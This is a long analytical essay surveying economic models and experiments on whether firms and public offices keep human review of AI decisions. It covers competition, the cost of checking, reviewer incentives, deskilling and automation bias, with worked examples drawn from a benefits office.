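Of the remedies they consider, only a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales it costs rival firms, closes the gap completely. In the example with seven firms, the tax would be 30% of a wage. Retraining and giving workers shares in the firm narrow the gap. A universal basic income and a tax on profits don't affect it, because neither changes whether automating one more task is profitable. Agreements among firms fail unless everybody joins and complies. Retaliation works poorly too, since firms can't easily observe each other's automation or undo their own.

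This result concerns income and profits, and it has little direct bearing on oversight. In the basic model, AI does every task as well as a person and nobody checks anything. The same structure could apply to review if, for example, one contractor's wrongful refusals made cities distrust every contractor. A contractor that dropped review would then keep the savings while sharing the damage with its competitors. The model gives no reason to think the shared damage would be large, so that would need separate evidence.

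### Checking as the scarce input

Human checking is central in the model that Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They assume that computing power and accumulated knowledge make AI work steadily cheaper, while checking still needs experienced people. The cost of checking a task is

c<sub>H</sub> = w × t/S,

where w is the checker's wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, and S is the checker's experience. A firm uses AI when it costs less than a worker. It can afford to check the result only when c<sub>H</sub> is below its checking budget, B.

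Take a wage of $40 an hour, a feedback time of half an hour and an experience score of 4. A check then costs $5. If experience falls to 1, the same check costs $20, and a firm with a budget of $10 stops checking. The AI is the same as before. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to fall in this way because juniors learn by doing the routine work that AI takes over. They also argue that experts' corrections become training data for their replacements, which would matter much less at a plateau. (More experience doesn't always make checking cheaper. If experts' pay rises faster than their speed, it makes checking more expensive.)

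These assumptions imply a limit on useful output. As computing power grows, AI eventually becomes cheaper than people at every task, but people can still afford to check only some of the work. The harmful remainder is the amount of AI work, times the share nobody reliably checks, times how far the AI departs from what people want. With 100 units of work, 60% of it unchecked and a departure of 10%, the remainder is 6 units. These units look like ordinary output until the errors surface, so measured output can rise while useful output falls.

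A firm pays for all its own checking but bears only part of the harm from its errors. Its checking also produces tools and precedents that help other firms. In Catalini and colleagues' model, spending on checks falls towards zero as the firm's share of the harm does. Buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work won't pay extra for it, so careful sellers lose business. All of this would apply even if AI stopped improving. However, the paper only sketches its account of competition, and nobody has estimated how much of the harm real firms bear.

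A firm could also use one AI system to check another's work. This is cheap, but if the two systems have the same blind spots, more work will appear to have been checked while the same errors get through. The model includes a large penalty for such shared errors, but the size of that penalty is assumed.

The model also assumes that AI drifts away from human intentions whenever it can do more than people have the resources to check. If people stopped overseeing it, its alignment would decay towards zero. This assumption fits a plateau badly, because a frozen system would get worse mainly when conditions around it changed.

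### Paying people to stay alert

Checking can be expensive even when plenty of skilled people are available. "The Human-AI Contracting Paradox" (Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, 2025) explains why, and "Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox" (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates and generalises the result. In the model, the employer can't observe how carefully a reviewer reads, so it pays for accurate final decisions. The reviewer knows how often the AI errs and chooses how much effort to make. Pay can't be negative, so the employer can't impose fines.

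Suppose that reading a file carefully costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches any error, while approving it unread costs nothing and catches none. The employer pays R for each correct decision, and the AI is wrong with probability p. A careful reviewer gains R − 1 per file. A careless one gains (1 − p)R on average, because the AI is usually right anyway. Careful reading is worth the reviewer's while only if

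R ≥ 1/p.

The employer has to pay at least $25 a file if the error rate is 4%, and $250 if it is 0.4%.

Careful reading still costs only $1 a file, so at the lower error rate it is worth doing if a wrong decision does more than $250 of harm. But to prevent one error, the employer has to pay for 250 files at $250 each, so it will buy careful reading only if that error would cost it at least $62,500. If an error costs less than that, the employer may save money by dropping review, even without any competitors. This result concerns oversight directly, and in the two-firm game it would add to what a company saves by dropping review.

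Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the necessary pay grows without limit as the error rate, p, approaches zero. For simple schemes, such as a fixed sum per correct decision, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For more complicated schemes, they prove only a weaker lower bound, proportional to the logarithm of 1/p for a risk-neutral reviewer. Reducing errors from 4% to 0.4% would raise this bound by about 70%, compared with a tenfold rise for simple schemes. A well-designed complicated scheme might therefore be much cheaper than a simple one, but the theorem doesn't establish by how much.

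The ban on fines also matters. If the employer could charge reviewers $250 for each missed error, paying them $1 a file would be enough. Few people would accept such a contract, but the threat of losing a professional licence works similarly. The model also leaves out reviewers who read carefully because they care about the claimants.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately plant AI errors in a small share of files and pay a bonus to reviewers who correct them. If 5% of files contain a planted error and the bonus is $20, careful reading earns an average of $1 a file, just enough to cover the effort. This works no matter how rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. But the planted errors have to look like real ones, and a benefits office would have to make sure that none of its fake refusals reached a claimant.

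Employers may also delay adopting better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a related effect in a model of finance, where better AI raises the pay needed to stop workers from shirking. A similar pattern may hold for skill, since *The Institutional Window* (2026) derives that firms with more reliable AI have to arrange more practice for their staff.

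Once AI stopped improving, the cost of keeping reviewers vigilant would stop rising, but it would stay high if AI was already very reliable. Once reviewers knew which kinds of files the fixed system tends to get wrong, though, they could read those carefully and approve the rest, which would cost much less than watching for errors in every file.

### Agencies without market rivals

A public benefits office can't lose its claimants to a competitor, so it could keep reviewing every file without going out of business. But its budget is limited and it has a queue of claims to process. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, reviewing 50,000 files a year takes 25,000 hours, or roughly fifteen full-time staff. Reviewing a 2% sample takes 500 hours. After a budget cut, managers may have to choose between a growing backlog and fewer reviews. Ministers will hear about the backlog within weeks, whereas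 a wrongful refusal may never come to light.

Bastani and Cachon's argument, which assumes only an employer and its staff, applies directly to such an office. The layoff model doesn't apply, because the office doesn't depend on its caseworkers' spending. Market competition can still affect the office's work through contracts. If a city always accepts the lowest bid for processing claims, its contractors face the same incentives as the firms in the two-firm game, and the city gets unreviewed decisions without having decided to drop review.

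A legislature can require every public office to keep human review and provide the money for it. If only one of the two companies kept review, it might lose contracts and eventually close, however good its intentions. But claimants can't go elsewhere when a public office makes mistakes, so pressure to correct them has to come from appeals, courts, journalists and elections.

Rivalry between states is the closest equivalent to market competition. Catalini and colleagues give each country a payoff equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. They assume that safety work slows the growth of capability, and conclude that both countries will cut safety to the minimum. But this payoff leaves out the harm from accidents, so in their model a country would cut safety even without a rival. The argument also no longer applies if capability has stopped growing. A similar argument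 about deployment would be stronger, since an army that requires human approval of every decision may react more slowly than an enemy with the same software, though this pressure hardly applies to housing claims.

### When dropping review loses money

Dropping review can also be a bad business decision, because the company may have to compensate people it harms, redo the work or replace lost customers. In the two-firm game, if these costs came to more than 3 for any company that dropped review, they would have the same effect as the fine.

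Whether they are large enough depends on the error rate. Suppose one of the contractors handles 50,000 claims a year and each review takes three minutes at $40 an hour, so review costs $100,000 a year. In the earlier example of sign-off, reviewers caught 1,000 errors a year when the system was wrong 4% of the time, so review pays for itself if each error would cost the company more than $100. With the better system they caught only 20, so each error would have to cost more than $5,000. If planted errors raised the catch rate to 90%, that threshold would fall to about $560, not counting the cost of the bonuses. Liability is therefore more likely to keep review in place if AI stops improving while it still makes frequent mistakes.

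Catalini and colleagues accept much of this. They expect firms to hire expert checkers where failure is expensive, as in healthcare and finance, and to drop them where the harm is diffuse or the law is weak. They also expect some companies to sell insured results, which would give them a direct interest in finding errors. The law also has to decide who pays for errors. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models how to divide liability between the AI's manufacturer, which chooses how accurate to make it, and the person who uses its predictions.

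The risk of losing customers is a weaker safeguard when the customer isn't the person harmed. The contractors' customers are cities, and a city may be happy with low prices and short queues while its residents suffer from the mistakes. Liability has a similar weakness, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. If a contractor pays $500 for a wrongful refusal only when the claimant appeals, and one in ten does, each wrongful refusal costs it $50 on average. Dropping review then saves money even with the system that gets 4% of claims wrong.

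## Models of skill loss when AI stays the same

Competition can push a company to drop human review, but even a company that keeps its reviewers may lose the ability to check the AI's work, because people get worse at tasks they stop doing. Several economists and mathematicians have modelled this loss. Their basic models mostly hold the AI fixed to keep the mathematics manageable, so they describe a capability plateau, though none was built to study one.

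### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker and a manager who decides how much the worker uses AI. Let u be the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1, and S the worker's skill. Output at any moment is

y = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u.

The term (1 − u)S is what the worker produces unaided, and the rest comes from using AI. The AI contributes α whoever uses it, β measures how much the result also depends on the user's skill, and γ makes each further increase in use less valuable. Skill changes over time according to

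dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S],

where S̄ is the worker's full potential and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Skill therefore moves towards a steady state, the level at which it settles when nothing outside changes. That level is S̄(1 − u), or potential times one minus AI use. A worker with u at 0.25 ends up with three quarters of their potential skill.

The AI's productivity (α and β) never changes in the model. Caosun and Aral list this as a limitation because real AI improves, but it means the model directly describes a plateau. Any change in output after the manager adopts AI comes from the worker.

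The simplest case is the skill-neutral one, where β = 1 and output reduces to y = S + αu − γu². One of the paper's examples uses γ = 1, κ = 0.3 and S̄ = 1, with a manager who discounts the future at a rate δ of 0.1 a year, or a horizon of about ten years. Suppose α is also 1.

Raising u slightly increases output today by α − 2γu for each unit of extra use. It also costs κS̄ = 0.3 units of skill a year. A unit of skill is worth 1/(δ + κ) = 2.5 in future output, because its effect fades at rate κ and the manager discounts what remains at rate δ. The cost of extra use is therefore 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, and the manager's best choice is

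u = (α − 0.75)/2 = 0.125.

When the worker starts using AI, skill is still 1 and output rises from 1 to about 1.109. Skill then declines towards 0.875. Output falls below its pre-adoption level after about 6.9 years and settles near 0.984, even though the AI is as good as it was on the first day.

A fully informed manager would still adopt the AI, because the gains come early and the permanent loss is small. Even with deskilling included, discounted output over all future years totals 10.16 with AI and 10 without it, so a warning about deskilling would not change the decision. Withdrawing the AI later would not help either. After 6.9 years skill is about 0.89, so output would immediately fall by 11%, and the worker would need 2.3 years of unaided practice to recover half of the lost skill.

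The result depends on how good the AI is:

| AI's own contribution (α) | AI use | Output at adoption | Final output | Final skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 0.125 | 1.109 | 0.984 | 0.875 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.50 | 0.375 | 1.422 | 1.047 | 0.625 |
| 2.00 | 0.625 | 1.859 | 1.234 | 0.375 |

If α is below 0.75, the manager doesn't use the AI. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the manager uses it and output eventually falls below its old level. Above 1.25, output ends up higher than before. But skill is lower in each successive row of the table. With α at 2, the worker produces 23% more than before AI but has little more than a third of their former skill, and a manager who looks only at output would consider this a success.

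Nobody in this model checks the AI's work or overrules it. Economic models of this kind measure output or knowledge, so any loss of oversight has to be inferred. The sign-off caseworkers in the earlier example caught 1,000 errors a year. If the number they catch is proportional to their skill, a fall in skill from 1 to 0.875 reduces it to 875, but if they need a skill of at least 0.9 to recognise a wrong refusal, the same fall reduces it to zero. The equations don't favour either assumption. Checking may also need different skills from doing the work, and Caosun and Aral acknowledge that using AI may make people better at evaluating its output, which their model leaves out.

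### When the manager has a shorter horizon than the worker

So far the manager has valued the future as the worker does, and has accepted an eventual loss of output in exchange for the early gains. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" for a worse outcome, in which the worker's total welfare, discounted at the worker's own rate, is lower than if the AI had never arrived. Workers who choose their own AI use can't fall into this trap, because they could always choose not to use it. It can occur only when someone with different priorities makes the decision for them.

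In the example with α = 1, the worker's discounted total is 10 + 2.5u − 10u². This is highest at u = 0.125 and drops below 10 once u exceeds 0.25. A manager chooses more than 0.25 if their discount rate is above 0.3, meaning a horizon shorter than about three years and four months. A manager with a two-year horizon would set u at 0.31. Output would jump to 1.21, fall below 1 after nearly four years, by which time that manager has probably moved on, and settle at 0.90. The worker's total would be 9.80.

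The trap can also arise because skill is valuable outside the job. Caosun and Aral consider its value to the worker, for example in finding another employer. The same reasoning seems to apply to claimants, who benefit if a caseworker can recognise a wrong refusal. A manager who ignores that benefit will choose more AI use than claimants would want.

Caosun and Aral suggest faster training, and judging managers by their workers' abilities several years later. They also recommend workflows that make results depend on the worker's judgement, such as having law associates draft their own analysis before they see the AI's version. These workflows usually reduce output somewhat at first, so a manager focused on the short term has little reason to choose them.

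When β is well below 1, workers can split into two groups. Less skilled workers gain more from AI, so they use it more, lose skill and then rely on it even more. Highly skilled workers gain little from it and keep practising. In one of the paper's examples, where potential skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 eventually lose all their skill, and those who start above that level reach 5. This split may be better for oversight than a uniform decline, because the remaining experts could check everyone else's work. But those experts will retire, and the juniors who should replace them are in the group that loses its skill.

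*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its capacity to do the work that AI doesn't cover falls much further, by 41% to 79% between 2035 and 2050. In Catrinescu's model, juniors can become seniors only by practising on the tasks AI hasn't taken over, and AI keeps taking over more of them, so these figures don't describe a plateau. At a plateau, the remaining tasks would mostly stop disappearing, but the firm would still have to give them to juniors.

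### Why people might not go back

In Caosun and Aral's model, skill recovers as soon as the worker stops using AI, but people may have no reason to stop. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which people tend to copy colleagues who are doing better. The value of unaided work equals the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, and AI-assisted work has a fixed value b. Practice moves skill towards 1, and reliance on AI moves it towards 0.

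A population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1. If nobody lost skill, people would go back to unaided work as soon as b fell below 1. But people who give up AI after long use start with almost no skill and earn little, so few colleagues copy them, and they may return to AI before they have relearned the work. At Lambiotte's default relearning speed, the population goes back to unaided work only if b falls below 0.32. When b is between 0.32 and 1, either a population of experts or a population of AI users can persist with the same AI.

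A temporary advantage can therefore have lasting effects. Lambiotte simulated populations in which a few people randomly try the other way of working. Each population started with mostly unaided workers and b at 0.6. Lambiotte raised b to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. Every population went back to mostly unaided work when the higher value lasted 15 units of time, but none did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months. But the skills in this example adjust over about five weeks, and a caseworker's knowledge of housing law would presumably fade much more slowly.

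Whether people can go back to working without AI depends on how fast they relearn, not how fast they forget, though faster forgetting means a shorter temporary advantage is enough to make them dependent. It also depends on who still has the skill. In one comparison, skill held by people who still worked unaided contributed about three times as much to the population's return as the same amount held by AI users. Two offices with the same average skill could therefore have very different chances of going back.

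This kind of lock-in can happen without a long contract or legal barrier. The thresholds are illustrative, because Lambiotte didn't fit the model to data. The people in the model also respond to current incentives and never plan ahead. A benefits office could decide to retrain its staff and accept worse results for two years, so the model probably fits freelancers or a profession without a central authority better than a single agency.

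### Shared knowledge

One person's skill can also benefit others. A caseworker who works out an unusual claim learns about that claimant. They may also learn something about how the rules apply, which helps colleagues once it is added to the office's guidance. The model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) centers on this shared knowledge, which people produce as a by-product of their own work.

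In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which people share, and specific knowledge of the case. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, as when a doctor observes the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease. Personal effort produces both kinds, but people make the effort only for the specific knowledge, because one person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own results. AI gives advice about the specific case, so people have less reason to make an effort when the advice is more accurate. They have more reason when there is more general knowledge, because it makes specific knowledge more useful.

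Let X be the stock of shared knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the general facts, and E the amount that one period's effort adds. In simplified notation, the next period's stock is given by

1/X<sub>next</sub> = 1/(X + E) + D,

where D represents how much the world changes between periods and makes old knowledge out of date. Suppose that D is 0.1 and that people add 5 each period. A stock of 5 then stays at 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. Now suppose that AI advice halves what people add, to 2.5. The stock drops to about 4.3 in the next period and would eventually settle near 3.9 if effort stayed there. But effort falls again, because less shared knowledge makes it less rewarding, and the stock falls further.

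Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for effort. If a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by less than 4%, shared knowledge settles at a lower but positive level, however accurate the AI is. If the response is stronger, shared knowledge eventually collapses to zero from any starting point when the AI's accuracy is above a certain threshold. Below that threshold, a society keeps a substantial stock of shared knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise its knowledge still collapses. More accurate AI raises the amount it needs to start with.

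The outcome therefore depends heavily on the level at which AI plateaus. If accuracy stops rising just below the threshold, a society that has kept enough shared knowledge can keep it indefinitely, but if it stops just above, shared knowledge keeps falling long after the AI has stopped improving. In Caosun and Aral's example, a higher plateau meant less skill but eventually more output. In this model, a higher plateau can also ruin decisions, because excellent advice about a particular case is worthless to people who have lost the general knowledge they need to use it.

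Nobody can say where the AI of late 2026 stands relative to this threshold. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strongly effort responds in any real occupation. Cutting effort by more than 4% for every 1% fall in the reward is a very strong response. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less responsive, so a complete collapse seems unlikely in licensed professions.

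This is easier to imagine where contributions are voluntary. Catrinescu reports that the programming forum Stack Overflow received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, but only 3,862 in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier. The decline began before language models and sped up after late 2022. With fewer questions, programmers leave fewer public answers for others to use, though they don't necessarily know less.

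The basic model leaves out the general knowledge that AI can produce itself, such as new results in games and formal proof, where a computer can check whether they are correct. When Acemoglu and colleagues add a steady supply of such knowledge to the model, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero, but it still shrinks as AI advice becomes more accurate.

### Worse advice, better sharing and older experts

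One remedy Acemoglu and colleagues propose is to limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding noise to it. If shared knowledge has already declined, they would first suspend the advice so that people have to learn for themselves, then allow it again with its accuracy permanently capped. Suspension comes too late if shared knowledge is already so low that it would collapse even without AI.

In the model, the best cap on AI accuracy is more than 80% of the collapse threshold when people share knowledge very effectively and effort responds strongly enough for a collapse to be possible. A regulator who overestimated the threshold by a quarter could therefore set the cap above the true threshold. If AI stopped improving, the regulator could at least adjust the cap gradually without having to react to new AI models.

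Adding noise to the AI's recommendations would also make a benefits office decide some claims wrongly now to protect knowledge that helps later claimants. The office would find this hard to justify to the people it refused. Having caseworkers decide a share of claims without AI might preserve some of the same knowledge, and a colleague could check those decisions before the office sends them.

Their other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, for instance by writing up difficult cases and sharing them between offices. In the model this always helps, and nobody has to accept worse advice. But the benefit grows slowly. Once pooling is extensive, each doubling of the community that shares knowledge raises the collapse threshold by about the same amount.

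Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations. The people in it are all alike and work for a single period, so they all make less effort at once when the reward for effort falls. Real societies have older experts who teach because they care about their students, their profession or their reputation, and AI advice to novices doesn't remove those motives. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers, who in anthropologists' accounts of human evolution helped to raise children after they could no longer have their own. The older experts would add to shared knowledge even if novices stopped learning, and in the model, a steady supply of new knowledge keeps the stock from reaching zero.

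This is a good objection to complete collapse, especially in the first decades of a plateau, when many people trained before AI would still be working. It is weaker over a longer period because, if few novices learn, there will eventually be few experts left to teach, and their contribution will shrink as well. A profession could prevent this by training a small number of people thoroughly, but somebody would have to pay for it.

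### Paying for people who can take over

Employers have their own reason to pay for some of this training, because AI sometimes fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that plans over two periods and uses an AI that outperforms its workers when it functions. With probability π the AI fails, and a worker has to do the task alone. The firm chooses h, the share of the workflow it routes through workers. A higher h lowers current output but preserves workers' ability to take over when the AI fails.

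A worker's skill stays level when

h = γ/(φπ + γ),

where γ now stands for the rate of forgetting and φ for the rate of learning. With values from one of the paper's examples, γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, the firm has to route 86% of the workflow through the worker if the AI fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. Failures are when workers practise doing the job alone, so a more reliable AI leaves less practice of that kind.

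A more reliable AI also gives the firm less reason to pay for practice. Suppose a year without AI would cost an office $4 million more if its staff were out of practice. Keeping them in practice is then worth $400,000 a year if the AI is down 10% of the time, but only $40,000 if it is down 1% of the time. Firms would therefore have a lasting reason to keep people in practice if AI stopped improving while it still failed often, but very little reason if it stopped at a high level of reliability.

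When workers can't easily leave, the AI's reliability affects how much fallback capacity the firm wants, but the quality of its work when it functions does not. The firm aims for staff who are just good enough to take over when the AI fails, and it focuses mostly on the least skilled, whose skills are easiest to improve.

The pattern can reverse if workers can change jobs. Workers care about the skills a job gives them, so firms that can't compete on pay can compete by offering practice, especially to skilled workers who are almost as good as the AI. This might keep some capable checkers in practice even where the AI rarely fails. But workers take their skills with them when they leave, and Singh and colleagues show that if workers respond only weakly to the skills on offer, firms invest less in skills than they would if workers couldn't move.

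Unreliable AI can also lower output before anyone loses skill. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) show that if an AI produces better work but fails as often as before, average output can fall. People put in less effort because they expect the AI to do more, so they are less prepared when it fails. This happens only under certain assumptions about how quickly the returns to extra effort diminish. Using a different model from Caosun and Aral's, Aouad and colleagues also find that more AI assistance can lower long-run output by eroding skill.

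Oversight requires more than fallback capacity. In Singh and colleagues' model, the worker always knows when the AI has failed and therefore when to take over. This is a reasonable assumption for an outage. But a wrongful refusal looks much like a correct one, and somebody has to notice the mistake before a person can take over. An office could keep enough practised staff to get through a month without AI and still have nobody checking for errors while the AI is running.

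## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

Skilled staff who review every file may still let errors through, because people tend to trust a system that is usually right. To measure how often this happens in experiments, researchers typically give people a mix of right and wrong advice, without telling them which is which, and count how often they follow the wrong advice.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) ran an early experiment of this kind with risk scores, which US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Participants made such predictions with or without an algorithm's help. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that participants who saw the algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice also had different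 effects on high-risk Black and white defendants.

A court that has never used an algorithm might gain by adopting one. But an office that already uses the software, and is deciding whether to keep the caseworker who signs off, needs to know whether her review improves the software's decisions. In Green and Chen's experiment, people made the algorithm's predictions less accurate.

### Following wrong advice

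Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors even after they have learned to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the physicians chose to use the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

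The gap is an average over six cases, and both groups had correct advice in three of them. If the errors affected only the other three, the gap in those three was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from not getting good advice rather than from following bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger gap. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

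*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) did include a group without AI, and its participants' work was close to that of a benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits, and gave each 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food-stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53% to 100%.

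For 35 of the questions, the researchers could compare right suggestions, wrong suggestions and no suggestion. Caseworkers answered 38% correctly on their own, 73% with a right suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%, so caseworkers were giving up answers they would have got right.

The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Those with an almost perfect chatbot (96% to 100% accurate) answered only 76% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers followed a bad chatbot about as readily as a good one, and their estimates of its accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, and more than a third failed an attention check. They might do better with a policy manual to hand, although a real office also has distractions.

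People may resist wrong advice more often if they commit to an answer first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases.

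But the physicians were much less likely to keep their own answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one. They kept it in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support in the sources. We can't be sure that the sources caused the difference, because the physicians judged the support themselves, and a persuasive wrong answer might have made its sources look better.

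### Officials and judges who disagree with the machine

Public officials don't always defer to algorithms. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) compared how 1,345 civil servants in the Netherlands responded to an algorithm's prediction and to an equivalent prediction from a human expert. It found no evidence of automation bias, a special trust in machines that would have made participants follow the algorithm more often. The experiment took place soon after a scandal over an algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made officials unusually wary.

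Judges often overrule risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of a risk-score tool in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them about 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool, either for people who went on to reoffend or for people who would not have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far doesn't suggest that judges rely too much on these tools. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores on sentencing declined over time.

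College admissions officers seem similarly hard to sway. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

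This is good evidence that the officers did not simply follow the score. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a mistake, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer and the score was only one of many items in each file. Officers who paid almost no attention to the scores would have produced the same result.

Disagreeing with an algorithm helps only if people do it in the right cases, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In a study by Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether they will misbehave. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a bail reform in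 Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones.

The same review gives a more encouraging example, in which staff on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the system had displayed it incorrectly, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could hear the caller and read the family's records, so they had some way to notice when a score made no sense.

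By contrast, the EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

### Gains in hospitals

Gommers and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reported the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI sorted the scans by risk, so that most went to one radiologist and the riskiest went to two, who could also see what the AI had marked as suspicious. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.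 Earlier results showed that using AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

At these rates, screening with AI would detect cancer in about 67 more of every 1,000 women who have it. This result is compatible with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who supplied many wrong suggestions and examined what happened in those cases. The Swedish trial measured the overall effect of a working system. Some of its radiologists may have followed bad suggestions, but the system's benefits outweighed any resulting harm.

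AI errors also did little damage in a randomised trial with pathologists. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 (10%), pathologists changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The radiologists did far worse with their simulated product.

Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. The researchers used a computer to try to distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't, but did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, though it could have gone undetected if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors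 would have written anyway.

### When review adds errors

If an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, a checker who catches 30% of the errors corrects 6 and leaves 14. Review can only help in this example because it leaves out correct decisions that the checker wrongly changes.

But the checker also sees 980 correct decisions, and she will sometimes overrule one. If she overrules just 1% of them, she adds about 10 errors, which brings the total to 24, compared with 20 if nobody had checked. If she overrules more than six of the 980, or about 0.6%, her review adds more errors than it removes.

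More generally, let p be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and q the share of its correct decisions that she spoils. The error rate after review is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)q.

Review reduces the number of errors only if

c/q > (1 − p)/p.

If p is 2%, the right-hand side is 49, so the checker has to be more than 49 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one. The table shows the results for other error rates, with c kept at 30% and q at 1%.

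| AI error rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 9 | 79 |
| 4% | 40 | 12 | 9.6 | 37.6 |
| 2% | 20 | 6 | 9.8 | 23.8 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 1.2 | 10 | 12.8 |

This checker is useful when the AI is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time. If the AI's error rate falls below that, she should become more selective or stop.

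The counts from the experiment by Chanda and colleagues imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions and wrong in 92. Physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those 92 cases, so they caught 34% of the AI's errors, close to the figure in the example. But they gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, or 10%. They made 128 errors in total, fewer than without the AI but more than the 92 they would have made by accepting its every answer.

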